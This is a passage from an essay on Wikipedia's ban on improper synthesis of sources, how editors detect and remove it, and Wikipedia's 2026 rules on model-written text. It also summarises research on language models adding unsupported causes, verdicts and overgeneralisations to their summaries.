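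Editors had argued over an even stricter rule ten years earlier. In a 2008 thread in *No original research/Archive 35*, from the policy's discussion page, an editor described a dispute over an article on allegations of state terrorism by the United States. One participant in that article had insisted that a source was off topic unless it contained the exact term "state terrorism". The editor who started the thread disagreed, using the example of background information, such as the blast radius of the Hiroshima bomb, in the section on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

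A physicist can describe a blast radius without a view on terrorism, so requiring sources to use the phrase would exclude the best source for a physical fact. It would also exclude a historian who called the bombing "terror against civilians" but admit one who used the exact phrase once in a footnote about something else. Still, the participant who wanted the rule had reason to worry that an editor could put the blast radius beside the number of civilians living within it, add a legal definition of terrorism, and leave readers to reach a verdict that no source had given.

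The policy's wording supports a demand for related sources, but it leaves "directly related" open, and neither a date nor a keyword settles what it means. Judging each case seems the better approach, provided that the editor who adds the background has to defend it. The checker's question is: *does this background only explain a term or a setting, or does it suggest something about the event itself, such as its cause or who was to blame?*

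### One sentence with several sources

Wikipedia's page on combining sources says that one compound statement can legitimately rest on more than one source, even if no single source contains all the information in it. An editor therefore goes too far in objecting to a sentence only because no single source supports all of it. The page also says that "some forms of synthesis are allowed", using "synthesis" to mean any joining of sources, not just the kind that the policy forbids.

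Suppose a local history says builders finished the Eastgate library in 1936, and the council report says it closed in March 2023. An editor writes, "The Eastgate library, built in 1936, closed in March 2023." Neither source contains this sentence, but together they support all of it. The essay suggests that combining sources this way can improve articles and help editors avoid the appearance of plagiarism. An editor who bases each paragraph on a single source tends to keep that source's order and selection of facts, even after changing all the words.

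The case against compound sentences is mostly practical. Words like "but" and "despite" go between the two halves, so that is where an editor is most likely to add a conclusion without noticing. If both references come at the end, readers can't tell which half each one supports, and anyone who opens only the local history will find nothing about the closure and may think the sentence is wrong. Putting each reference right after the part it supports prevents most of this confusion.

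The policy supports the essay's position, since it forbids combining sources only when the combination reaches or implies a new conclusion. A checker can test for this by splitting the sentence in two: "Builders finished the Eastgate library in 1936. It closed in March 2023." The split loses no meaning. If the original had said that the library closed "despite" dating from 1936, the split would lose the suggestion that its age should have protected it, and that suggestion would need a source.

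Small additions can slip in at the joint too. "The Eastgate library closed after 87 years of lending" looks like simple subtraction, and 2023 minus 1936 is indeed 87. But the local history gives the date of the building. The army may have used it as a depot during the war, or it may have started as a school. The question here is: *if the sentence is split into its parts, does each part have a source, and does any meaning disappear?*

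### Neutral sentences that imply something in context

In 2022 editors disagreed about whether a sentence that is neutral on its own can be synthesis. Splitting a sentence into parts doesn't reveal an implication that depends on the sentence before it.

Some editors argue that placement alone can't turn an accurate, well-sourced sentence with no loaded words into synthesis. If the sentence would be acceptable in one article, they find it hard to see how it could become original research in another. They regard a complaint about its position as a complaint about balance, which Wikipedia covers in a separate policy. If placement were enough, they say, an editor who disliked a fact could call it synthesis without finding anything wrong with it.

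Editors on the other side would object if an article on the leader of Aldmere's council said, "She voted to close the Mill Lane library in March 2023. In June her brother bought the building." Land records support the purchase, and the second sentence would be ordinary history in an article on the building. In the leader's biography, it implies that she was corrupt, and the editor has no source for that. She may not have known that her brother wanted the building, or he may have outbid four others at a public auction, but the reader can't tell.

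The policy supports this side. In its Smith and Jones example, it rejects a whole paragraph, even though the Harvard definition of plagiarism that the paragraph includes would be neutral elsewhere. The ban on implying a conclusion by combining material would make little sense if editors could look at only one sentence at a time.

The other side is still right that the sentence about the brother isn't synthesis by itself. The synthesis is in the passage, and an objector who says so is less likely to end up in an argument about whether the purchase happened. It also leaves more ways to repair the text. An editor could move the purchase to the article on the building, or find a newspaper investigation of the sale and report what it concluded. A checker should ask: *does this sentence imply something here that it wouldn't imply somewhere else?*

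### The questions in order

The procedure below follows the policy unless the wording is unclear, in which case it follows the better argument. Checking what the sources state before considering implications is quickest, because many passages will need only the first two steps.

1. **Split the passage into single statements and look for each one in the cited sources.** Set aside any statement that isn't there.
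2. **Read the passage again in its place, with the sentences around it.** Write down anything it suggests beyond the single statements, including anything that a joining word adds or that the sentence wouldn't imply elsewhere. If this produces nothing, and step 1 left nothing over, stop.
3. **Search for a reliable source that makes the remaining claim about the same subject.** If there is one, correct the reference and stop.
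4. **If the claim rests on a deduction, a calculation or a rule, try to repeat the step.** Check that the sources use the same terms, dates and measures, and that they supply every fact the step needs. If they do, the claim is probably safe, though the policy protects arithmetic more clearly than logic.
5. **If part of the passage is background, ask what it does there.** Keep it if it only explains a term or a setting. If it suggests a cause or assigns blame, treat that suggestion as a claim that needs a source.
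6. **If the claim is only implied, ask whether most readers would draw it and whether an ordinary account would put the same facts together.** Where readers would draw it and the arrangement is the editor's own, separate the facts or remove one. Where the arrangement is ordinary, adding context may be enough.
7. **Remove any stated claim that has no source and that step 4 doesn't justify.**

The sentence about Eastgate's 87 years of lending fails at step 1 because neither source gives that figure. If a search at step 3 finds no source for it, step 4 shows that the missing fact is the date the library began lending books. An editor can redo the subtraction with that date or, if it can't be found, go back to "built in 1936".

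## How editors find and remove a synthesis

Almost any Wikipedia editor can delete a passage as a synthesis, and almost any other can restore it. No official decides whether the passage is a synthesis. In *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 40*, which covers the end of 2017, someone asks for an answer from a person with the "final" say, and another editor replies that there is no such person. Editors instead follow a customary series of steps, with more people involved in the later ones. The burden of proof starts with whoever doubts the passage and shifts during the process.

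### Reading the source and asking for the passage

An editor who suspects synthesis first has to check whether the cited source makes the claim. This can settle the matter at once, but two people can also read the same paragraph and disagree. In a September 2022 thread in *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 48*, editors disputed a statement that lavender oil is poisonous "in amounts as small as 5 millilitres". According to a cited article about essential oils as a group, the risk depended on the oil, and 5 millilitres could threaten a child's life. One editor concluded that the figure wasn't about lavender, because the study behind it hadn't included lavender. Another replied that the sources covered lavender and generalised deliberately, so the objector was the one doing original research. Neither discussed the fact that the warning was about children, which the disputed sentence left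 out.

Checking can also be slow. In 2024 an editor complained on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard about a table of party totals in an article on California's elections to the US House of Representatives. To check the table, a reader would have to find and add up about 240 numbers scattered through the article. The reply was that the addition was tedious but not complex, and that verification doesn't have to be easy.

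If the doubter can't find the claim, the next step is to ask the editor who added it for the passage that supports it. Wikipedia's policy requires whoever adds material to be able to cite a source for it. In October 2016, for example, editors argued over pictures that one editor had been adding of volaticotheres with fully developed wings. Published studies describe these extinct mammals as gliders, much like flying squirrels. *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 38* records that the editors argued about finger bones, tooth wear and whether a fossil bed had been a river delta before the objector asked for a single source that even mentioned powered flight.

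Anyone can see whether an editor has produced a source, even though most people can't judge an argument about finger bones. The defender's best source was a paper that called the animals "volant", a word that, as the objector pointed out, covers both flying and gliding. A third editor said that the claim was original research unless a peer-reviewed article made it, and suggested that the defender write up the case for a palaeontology journal.

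Editors also need to see the text around a quoted passage. In a 2017 dispute over whether Islamic law ever lets a woman have two husbands at once, one editor quoted a commentary on the marriages of women captured in war. An opponent then supplied the sentences just before the quotation, which explained that captivity normally ended the earlier marriage if the husband had stayed behind. Read with those sentences, the commentary no longer appeared to support two simultaneous marriages. The opponent repeatedly asked for one scholarly source that drew the conclusion, but the claim's defenders responded with their own reasoning from religious texts.

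### Tags and the talk page

An editor who objects to a passage and gets no satisfactory answer can tag it. The tag prints "improper synthesis?" after the text. Its instructions, *Template:Synthesis inline/doc*, describe it as a good-faith way to leave a colleague's text in place for a while so that they can show where it was first published.

An editor who adds the tag must also explain the concern on the article's talk page, the discussion page attached to every article, unless someone has already done so. If no explanation appears within 24 hours, other editors may remove the tag. Once there is an explanation, the author of the passage has a few days to provide a published source for it, and after that the objector can generally edit or remove the text.

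The instructions illustrate the tag with the policy's paragraph about Smith, Jones and plagiarism, using the *Chicago Manual of Style* in place of the Harvard manual. The tag comes at the end of the paragraph, right after the manual's definition of plagiarism. A reader who saw only the tag might look up the definition, find it in the manual and decide that the tag was a mistake. The fault is that the paragraph implies a verdict on Jones, which the objector can explain only on the talk page.

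Wikipedia's essay on handling original research allows a longer wait of seven days before removal. It makes exceptions for text that is clearly false, ridiculous or offensive, and for unsourced contentious claims about living people, which editors must remove immediately. If an article hinted that the leader of Aldmere's council was corrupt because her brother bought a closed library, an editor would remove the hint before discussing it. The essay also recommends warning people who add original research, and says that persistent offenders may lose the right to edit.

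On the talk page, the objector should say what conclusion the passage adds, and the defender should produce a source for it or show that the passage doesn't imply it. Skipping this stage tends to weaken a complaint. In 2017 an editor asked the noticeboard about a section of the article on secularism in Turkey, which seemed to use scattered sources to argue that the state isn't really secular. The first reply was about procedure, because the editor had removed roughly a third of the article and come to the noticeboard without raising the matter on the talk page.

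### The noticeboard, the wider discussion and deletion

Editors who can't settle a dispute over an article can take it to the no original research noticeboard. The complainant describes the passage and links to it, the defender gets another chance to produce a source, and editors with no stake in the article give their opinions. These opinions aren't binding, but if several uninvolved editors agree with the complaint, the defender has a good reason to give in.

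Outside editors don't always respond when asked for an opinion. In December 2017 an editor challenged a claim that a certain edition of the novel *Cogewea* "is used widely in post-secondary classrooms". The editor who wrote the claim had supported it by collecting course syllabi. It took four days and two reminders to get an outside opinion. The editor who finally answered thought the claim should probably be removed, because nobody knew how many literature courses there were to compare with.

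A request for comment invites opinions from across the site, usually on the article's talk page. When the discussion has finished, an editor may close it by summarizing what the participants agreed on. Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions gives the closer some discretion in judging borderline agreement, but the closer may not use it to impose a personal preference. The closer therefore judges whether the participants agreed that a passage is a synthesis, not whether it is one. If they did agree, an editor can remove the text and point to the discussion when someone tries to restore it.

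Editors sometimes object to a whole article. In August 2022 an editor argued that Wikipedia's article on a "2019–2021 Persian Gulf crisis" combined many separate incidents, most with their own articles, into one crisis that reliable sources didn't describe. Even if every incident was real and well sourced, the title would still be a synthesis. Another editor found a BBC page explaining "the crisis in the Gulf", which suggested that the subject was legitimate but the article had grown too broad. Only two people besides the first editor joined the discussion, so after about three weeks the first editor nominated the article for deletion.

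A nomination opens another discussion, in which editors argue for keeping or deleting the article. The nominator has to explain why it shouldn't exist, and a defender's best answer is usually a reliable source that treats the subject as a single thing. A quicker process, called proposed deletion, stops if an editor objects. Often, editors can fix the problem without deleting the article. In November 2017, an editor reported that the article on national trauma had no references. A second editor found scholarly books on the concept but thought that contributors had chosen the examples themselves, and a third deleted the list of examples. Within about two days of the complaint, the second editor had rewritten the article with references and a shorter list.

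### A dispute over four equal quarters

One dispute, in October 2016, concerned a table of historical population figures in the article on the history of Transylvania. One row gave the Szeklers, Hungarians, Saxons and Romanians 25% each. The dispute went from complaint to outcome in less than three days.

The source was a 16th-century Latin text by Antun Vrančić. In the translation quoted on the noticeboard, he says that three nations live in Transylvania and that he would add the Romanians, "who are easily equal in number [to the others]" but have no liberties or nobility. He gives no percentages. An editor asked whether the figures were a good interpretation of the text, and the first reply, 19 minutes later, was "of course not". The respondent pointed out that if the Romanians equalled the other three peoples put together, they would make up 50% and the others about 16.7% each. Since "easily"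 could mean "more than", the split might also be 40% Romanian and 20% for each of the others.

A defender of the figures replied that the Latin compared the Romanians with each of the other peoples separately. This argument had some merit. If the Romanians were exactly as numerous as each of the Szeklers, the Hungarians and the Saxons, then all four groups were the same size, and each made up 25% of the population, provided that nobody else lived there.

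But the deduction works only if "easily equal" means "exactly equal". Another editor explained the problem with a pack of cards. Suppose someone draws 20 cards and reveals only that the hearts are easily equal in number to any other suit. It doesn't follow that there are five of each suit, because the hand could hold seven hearts, seven clubs, five spades and one diamond. Hearts would then be 35% of the hand, and their share could be higher in other hands.

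The defender accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion, arguing that most of the table consisted of estimates and that an equal split is the fairest estimate when a source gives no further detail. The defender offered to put a tilde before each figure to mark it as approximate. But readers would have taken the tilde to mean that the true share was near 25%, and Vrančić's words don't establish even that.

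Two more editors then proposed the same remedy of quoting the text and leaving out the figures. The defender agreed not to restore the figures and planned to look for a scholarly work that drew on Vrančić instead. A scholarly work was the right place to look, since Wikipedia could report an estimate published by a historian who had studied the text.

The person who wanted the figures in the article had to support them, and couldn't do so from this source. Nobody had to prove the figures wrong. One objector said it would be original research to claim that the shares were definitely not 25%, and later conceded that 25% "could be a good guess".

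Editors on the noticeboard can also reach a sound decision without reading the passage closely. In November 2017 a contributor had multiplied the 13,774 rapes reported in one year by a study's figure of 3% for malicious false allegations, and got 413. Two editors rejected this because the numbers came from different sources and the percentage was rounded. The true percentage could have been anywhere from 2.5% to 3.5%, which would give a result from about 344 to 482. But none of the replies mentioned that the contributor's text described the 3% as a share of the false allegations, which it put at 12% of the total. On that reading, the answer would be about 50.

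### The guideline of March 2026

Six editors helped settle one row of the Transylvanian table. A language model can write a whole article of such claims in less time than it took to write the first reply. It can also make the same kind of mistake. Wikipedia's information page on large language models warns that they sometimes draw conclusions that no single source contains.

In November 2025 editors adopted their first general restriction on model-written articles, a guideline against using language models to generate new articles "from scratch", quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). It didn't cover additions to existing articles, and *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors saw it as a placeholder. The editor Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed its replacement, worried about software agents as well as people. A suspected bot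 called TomWikiAssist had written several articles early in March 2026, and Lebleu told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* also reports that complaints about model text were overwhelming editors.

Editors approved the replacement on 20 March 2026 by 40 votes to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions:

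- **Refining one's own writing.** Editors may ask a model for suggestions and use some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The guideline warns that a model can change a sentence so that its sources no longer support it.
- **Translation.** Editors may use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias into English under a separate set of rules. They need to know the original language well enough, as Quartz explains.

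The information page limits the first exception to things like spelling, punctuation and the occasional overlong sentence, and counts any fundamental rephrasing as forbidden rewriting. This is relevant to synthesis because a model asked to improve the flow of two sentences may well join them with "but" or "as a result".

The information page also covers model-written text that is already in an article. If editors are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote the text, they "are not obligated to look past the content's origins" and identify particular faults, and they can presume that it is unsuitable. Whoever added the text, or wants to restore it, must show that it complies with policy, and according to the page, other editors are likely to dispute their case.

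Enforcement has moved from finding bad inferences to finding text written by a model. Under the older procedure, an editor who tags a synthesis has to say what is wrong with it, and the author can answer with a source. To remove model text, however, an editor only has to show that a model wrote it, and a source for one sentence won't necessarily keep the rest from being removed.

Editors can use the usual deletion routes for model-generated articles, either nominating them as unsuitable for an encyclopedia or proposing them for uncontested deletion. They can also move an article to the site's drafts area if there is a reasonable prospect that someone will fix it. An earlier rule lets administrators delete some of these articles without a discussion, because editors need to remove bogus text as quickly as others can generate it, according to the rationale quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors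 Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. But according to the information page, the rule's criteria are technical and seldom apply, and editors aren't expected to rely on it.

The information page isn't a policy or guideline. Some editors naturally write like a language model, so the guideline requires more than signs of style to justify sanctions against anyone. It recommends looking at the person's recent edits and checking whether the text complies with the content policies, which means reading the sources.

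### Wiki Education's review of flagged articles

The presumption makes sense only if text from models usually fails Wikipedia's standards. The most detailed figures on this come from Wiki Education, which trains students and academics to edit the site and brings in about 19% of the English Wikipedia's new active editors. In January 2026 it published *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, which reports what its staff found when they checked their participants' work.

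The organisation's staff listed all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or just under 6%. None of the flagged articles was created before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. About half of the staff spent a month in summer 2025 reviewing the 178 articles.

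Only about 12 of the 178 flagged articles (7%) cited invented sources, fewer than the reviewers had expected. The rest cited real and relevant publications. The greater problem was that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that the cited source didn't contain what the article said. In most of the 178, nearly every sentence with a citation had this fault. A reviewer who only checked that the sources existed would have passed almost all of these articles.

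Wiki Education's staff moved some of the recent articles back to the participants' practice pages, cut others down to a few sentences and proposed the worst for deletion. Other editors cancelled several of those proposals, even though Wiki Education considered the articles' contents entirely fabricated.

These figures support the presumption less firmly than they seem to. The review covered only articles that Pangram had flagged, so it left out the 2,900 that Pangram had passed, including any model-written ones it missed. The review also gives no failure rate for articles that students wrote themselves, and new editors make citation mistakes too. A rate of 10% would strongly support the presumption, but at 60% a flag would give reviewers very little information. Staff could estimate this rate by checking a random sample of unflagged articles, ideally mixed with flagged ones so that they didn't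 know which were which. In this review, they knew that Pangram had flagged everything they read.

The two-thirds figure is also not a rate of synthesis, because invented facts and true facts with the wrong reference fail verification too. Wiki Education didn't publish a count that separates these from unstated conclusions.

A synthesis can also pass verification. The sentence that joins Aldmere's library closures to its later reading results with "and" would pass if the writer cited the right report for each half. So we can't tell whether an article contains a synthesis from whether it passed or failed.

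The flagged articles came from models available up to mid-2025, and Wiki Education cautioned that its findings might not hold through 2026. Its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, still described the same weakness at a panel that September. According to *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), an account of the panel, Ross said that models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that AI usually "completely breaks down" when it has to link a particular claim to a particular source.

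### What the presumption saves and what it costs

The best argument for judging text by its origin is that reviewers don't have enough time to judge it any other way. Wiki Education found that its staff would spend far longer verifying a model's article than researching and writing one themselves. The editor who pastes in the article may have spent only a few minutes on it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites similar findings by Zhou and colleagues, who concluded that models make complex Wikipedia tasks easier to attempt but leave editors responsible for evaluating and verifying the output.

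Spot checks can easily miss false sentences. If one sentence in ten is false, a proportion the information page uses as an illustration, a reviewer who checks three sentences at random will find nothing wrong about 73% of the time. Reviewers also can no longer rely on the quality of the prose. Ross says that editors used to judge how far to trust newcomers partly by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject, but a model can now produce text that gives both impressions.

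The first argument against the presumption is that the origin of a text is very often uncertain. A footnote on the information page acknowledges this but adds that many cases are still clear, such as when an editor says where the text came from when asked. In unclear cases, people have to rely on style or a detector, and an innocent editor has no obvious way to prove that he or she wrote a paragraph. A contributor to the online discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* describes being wrongly accused after 16 years as an editor. According to this account, which gives one side of an unfinished dispute, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee dismissed the resulting complaint and the Wikimedia Foundation's safety team rejected another without giving a reason.

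A research team ran student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT through the AI-text detector Pangram. It classed all of them as human, so false alarms on ordinary prose of that kind appear to be rare. Wiki Education did get false alarms on bibliographies and outlines. Several other flags correctly identified AI text but pointed to the wrong person, because a participant had copied a section of an existing article that someone else had generated.

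Old student essays can't show how a detector treats writing that a person has legitimately polished with a model. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested commercial detectors on published abstracts and found that they penalised acceptable AI-assisted editing and added to the risk for English learners who use AI to translate. Wikipedia allows some AI-assisted editing and translation, so honest editors could run into the same problem. The study also found that more than 96% of AI-labelled rewrites got past Pangram and GPTZero, another detector, once a tool had "humanized" them, so the people who try hardest to hide a text's origin are the least likely to be caught.

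Editors will also remove some sound text. According to the information page, models often produce accurate statements. It lists one surviving article, "Artwork title", that began as raw model output. Under the presumption, an editor could remove a correct and well-cited paragraph without checking it. Readers would lose little if someone rewrote the paragraph soon, but on an obscure subject that might take years.

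Checking whether a language model wrote an article is a poor substitute for reading it when editors are looking for synthesis. The cases involving Transylvanian percentages, winged mammals and the Persian Gulf crisis all predate ChatGPT, so a search for model-written text would have missed them. A detector can help editors choose which articles to read first, but it can't show which sentence draws a conclusion that the sources don't state.

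### Asking contributors to quote the source

In *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, its mid-2026 update, Wiki Education says it treats a flag from the detector Pangram only as a sign that a person should check the text, not as proof that a model wrote it. If Pangram flags text in a live article, staff first remove the text. They then ask the contributor to confirm each claim by quoting the cited paragraph that it summarises. If the contributor can do this, the text may go back. Otherwise, staff ask the contributor to keep it out of the encyclopedia.

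This extends the old request for a supporting passage to every claim at once. The contributor finds the passages, and the reviewer compares a sentence with a paragraph instead of searching a book. Innocent contributors can also defend their work, because someone who read the sources can find the paragraphs again whether or not the detector was right. The reviewer should still check some of the quotations in context, as the sentences missing from the commentary on captives' marriages show.

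Pangram's flags have become less common since Wiki Education began to intervene. Wiki Education had expected about 25% of its participants to add model text to live articles in the autumn of 2025, but Pangram flagged only 5%. By the first half of 2026, the share of student contributions that Pangram flagged, including drafts and exercises, had fallen from its peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. Some participants probably stopped using models to write, but others may have learned to disguise the text. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much model text Pangram misses.

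Asking for a paragraph works well against a conclusion that the text states outright, but less well against one that it only implies. A student who had written that the library closures set back reading in Aldmere would find no paragraph to quote in either report. For the version with "and", the student could quote the council on the first half and the inspectors on the second, and the text would go back into the article. To catch the implied conclusion, the reviewer has to write out what the two halves suggest together and ask for a paragraph that states it.

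## How unstated conclusions enter model summaries

Reviewers who have to write out what a passage implies will work faster if they know which conclusions language models tend to add. Published examples include causes or deductions that link two reported facts, remarks on why something matters, findings extended to more people than a study tested, facts about two people or things combined as if they were one, and verdicts at the end of an answer. A sentence can fit more than one of these kinds, as when a closing verdict also states a cause.

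### Causes and deductions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) produced with the BBC, reports how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters asked the questions in May and June 2025, and their journalists checked the answers. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Microsoft's assistant Copilot linked the public reaction to the gesture with Musk's resignation as an adviser to President Trump, implying that one had led to the other. The ZDF page it cited was a photo gallery that didn't specifically address the question.

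The reaction and the resignation both happened. But EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors that the journalists found, reports that nothing on the public record shows that one caused the other. Copilot made the same mistake as a writer who blames Aldmere's library closures for its reading results.

The link can also be an inference. The assistant Perplexity found nothing about a Nazi salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB and concluded that, according to the site, Musk hadn't given one. The site may have had nothing about a salute, but that doesn't mean it reported that there wasn't one.

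Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give a less obvious example in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*. Their system, STORM, researches a topic online and writes an encyclopedia article about it. Its article on Lahaina, a port town in Hawaii, included the claim that religion had always been "the paramount aspect of Hawaiian life in Lahaina". The cited source covered religion in Hawaiian life but didn't mention Lahaina. What holds for the islands in general may not hold for one town, though the deduction seems natural because Lahaina is in Hawaii.

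Joining words are a good place to look for such links. Wikipedia editors who clean up model-written text keep a list of its typical features, and in an August 2025 version they wrote that "however" and "in contrast" inherently imply synthesis. That claim is too strong, because a source may draw the contrast itself. Checking for these words also wouldn't have helped with the Lahaina sentence, which contains no joining word.

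### Remarks on significance

The same list, Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, gives many examples of remarks about why something matters. An article on Catalonia's statistical institute dated its founding to 1989 and added that this marked "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". An article on the Philippine town of Bacnotan explained that its name was a Spanish version of an older one and added that this "highlights the enduring legacy of the community's resistance", although a Spanish spelling in official documents is not evidence of resistance.

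Many of these remarks come at the end of a sentence, after a word such as "highlighting", "reflecting" or "underscoring". According to the guide, such comments are "usually synthesis or unattributed opinions". A remark is synthesis if it builds on facts in the text, and otherwise it is an opinion. The "pivotal moment" remark is an opinion, because a founding date is no evidence that the founding was pivotal.

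A draft article on the linguist Jacques Blois is closer to synthesis. It listed publications that had cited his work, including a journal in 2004 and conference proceedings in 2010, and concluded that the citations "illustrate Blois' lasting influence". A reader could check every citation, but the draft added the judgment about his influence. Scholars also cite old work to disagree with it or to show that they have read it.

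According to the guide, chatbots that search the web may attribute a remark on significance to a named source, as in "Roger Ebert highlighted the lasting influence", whether or not the source says anything close. The guide says these false attributions are more common in text from tools released in 2025 or later. They are in one way easier to check, because a checker can open Ebert's review, but a reader who doesn't open it will take the model's opinion for Ebert's.

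The guide is advice from a group of editors, not policy, and it warns that people also write this way. That warning matters to an editor trying to prove that a model wrote the text, but much less to one who only wants to know whether a source supports the remark.

### Findings that cover more than the study did

A trial in young people with type 2 diabetes concluded that the drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A summary by Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) uses this example to show how a model can broaden a finding. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it added "safe", which wasn't in the trial's conclusion.

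Broadened findings fit the definition of an unstated conclusion less neatly than false causes do, because a model can broaden a finding by dropping a qualification, without combining two passages. But dropping a qualification can still create a new claim. Here, the broader claim depends on the premise that what happened to these patients over 26 weeks will happen to similar patients in general, which isn't in the trial's conclusion.

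The same thing can happen with places. In an answer to the BBC, ChatGPT gave a figure of only seven bird flu cases "in the UK and Europe", but the figure was for the UK alone.

### Two people or things treated as one

When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked about Ukraine's minerals deal, ChatGPT said that President Volodymyr Zelensky had called it "balanced and fair". The quote came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then his economic affairs minister, and EBU notes that the cited source had the right name. When the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne asked about the name "Gulf of America", ChatGPT mistakenly described a plan to rename the Persian Gulf instead of the Gulf of Mexico.

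Anyone who opened a good source would spot these mistakes. A summary that merges two people's lives can be much harder to catch, because every fact in it may be correct. Suppose that Aldmere's council minutes name a J. Marsh as chair of the library committee, and a court report says that a J. Marsh was fined for fraud. A model writes, "J. Marsh, who chaired the library committee, was fined for fraud." Each half of the sentence has a source, but joining them adds the unstated conclusion that the two records are about the same J. Marsh. Checking each half separately would not reveal this unless the checker also asked whether both were about the same person.

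### Verdicts at the end

ChatGPT ended an answer to Radio France about Trump's tariffs with a summary saying that "exaggerated figures and a controversial calculation method" had been used to justify them. It cited no source for this conclusion. But nearly all the sources in the rest of the answer were from Radio France, so readers might assume that the conclusion came from there too.

A closing sentence that only summarizes referenced points doesn't need its own reference, so it's easy to overlook a judgment that goes beyond those points. A checker can look for each part of the judgment in the earlier sentences. If the claim that the figures were exaggerated doesn't appear in any of them, the closing sentence has added it.

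Some model summaries also attribute their conclusion to a named source. An answer from Google's assistant Gemini to the Canadian broadcaster CBC included the summary that CBC News "emphasizes" that climate change created the conditions for the Los Angeles fires, but none of the five links in the answer led to CBC.

### What researchers have counted

No study in the table below counted unstated conclusions as a separate category. Each counted something that overlaps with them.

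| Study | Texts | Models | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 100 encyclopedia articles by STORM | GPT-4 | A sentence that its citations don't support | About 15% of sentences |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | 4,900 summaries of research papers | Ten models, up to March 2025 | A broader type of conclusion than the original had | 14% to 71% of summaries by recent models, on medical abstracts with a plain prompt |
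| EBU | 2,709 answers to 30 news questions | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, mid-2025 | Significant added opinion that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of the 2,221 answers that referred to its content |

These rates use different units, so a lower figure in one row doesn't mean the fault is rarer there. If a model added an unstated conclusion to one sentence in 50, at random, about 10% of its five-sentence answers would contain at least one, compared with about 64% of its 50-sentence reports.

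### Unsupported sentences in STORM's articles

Shao and colleagues got the 15% figure by using a small model, Mistral 7B-Instruct, to check whether the cited passages supported each sentence. One of the researchers then picked ten articles at random and read every sentence in them that Mistral had marked as unsupported. Some were supported after all. Others had no citation, or were fragments created when the software split a sentence in the wrong place.

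The researcher sorted the remaining errors into three groups. The most common was "improper inferential linking", as in the sentence about Lahaina. The other two were inaccurate paraphrases, such as a wrong completion date for the Crimean Bridge, and irrelevant sources, such as a guide to a video game's performance cited in an article on the material LK-99.

This is evidence that GPT-4, when writing from sources, was more likely to connect facts badly than to invent them. But it doesn't show how many sentences contained an unstated conclusion. The 15% includes all three groups and Mistral's false alarms, and only one person sorted the errors. The researcher also didn't read the sentences that Mistral had accepted, so the count would miss any unstated conclusion that Mistral accepted because it seemed to follow from the cited passages.

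Shao and colleagues also asked ten experienced Wikipedia editors to compare STORM's articles on 20 topics with articles by a simpler system. Two editors reviewed each pair. They preferred STORM's article in 26 of the 40 comparisons but gave the two systems almost the same average mark for verifiability. The top mark on that scale required strict adherence to the ban on original research. The researchers found that when editors preferred the simpler system, STORM had often lost marks for speculation and unverifiable connections.

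The editors complained 11 times about unrelated material in STORM's articles, but not all of these complaints were about unstated conclusions. One was about a digression on the rock band KISS in an article on an Australian football final, which may be irrelevant but adds no claim. Another editor objected to linking Typhoon Hinnamnor to climate change unless a source had made the connection, which is a complaint about synthesis.

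### Broader conclusions in science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three types of broad conclusion in the summaries: statements about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"; results stated in the present tense; and recommendations. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained one of these and the original didn't.

Among recent models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened the conclusions of the fewest medical abstracts (14%) and LLaMA 3.3 70B the most (71%), with ChatGPT-4o at 48%. These percentages slightly understate the tendency, because 20 of the 100 abstracts already had a broad conclusion and couldn't be counted as broadened. LLaMA broadened 71 of the other 80, or 89%.

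The researchers also compared three models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect, so these papers can clearly be summarised without broadening their conclusions.

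However, much of this count reflects verb tense. General statements and recommendations are usually in the present tense too, so a summary can count as overgeneralised just for changing a result from the past tense to the present. For example, one study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest coffee "does not significantly increase" them. In the detailed figures for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense, for every model and prompt.

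Many readers would accept the sentence about coffee as a paraphrase, and few editors would delete it as original research, although Peters and Chin-Yee have a point that the past tense limits a result to the people in the study. A recommendation missing from the paper is a clearer case of an unstated conclusion. One study described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach, particularly for men. The older models turned a description into a recommendation in no more than 5% of summaries, whichever prompt the researchers used.

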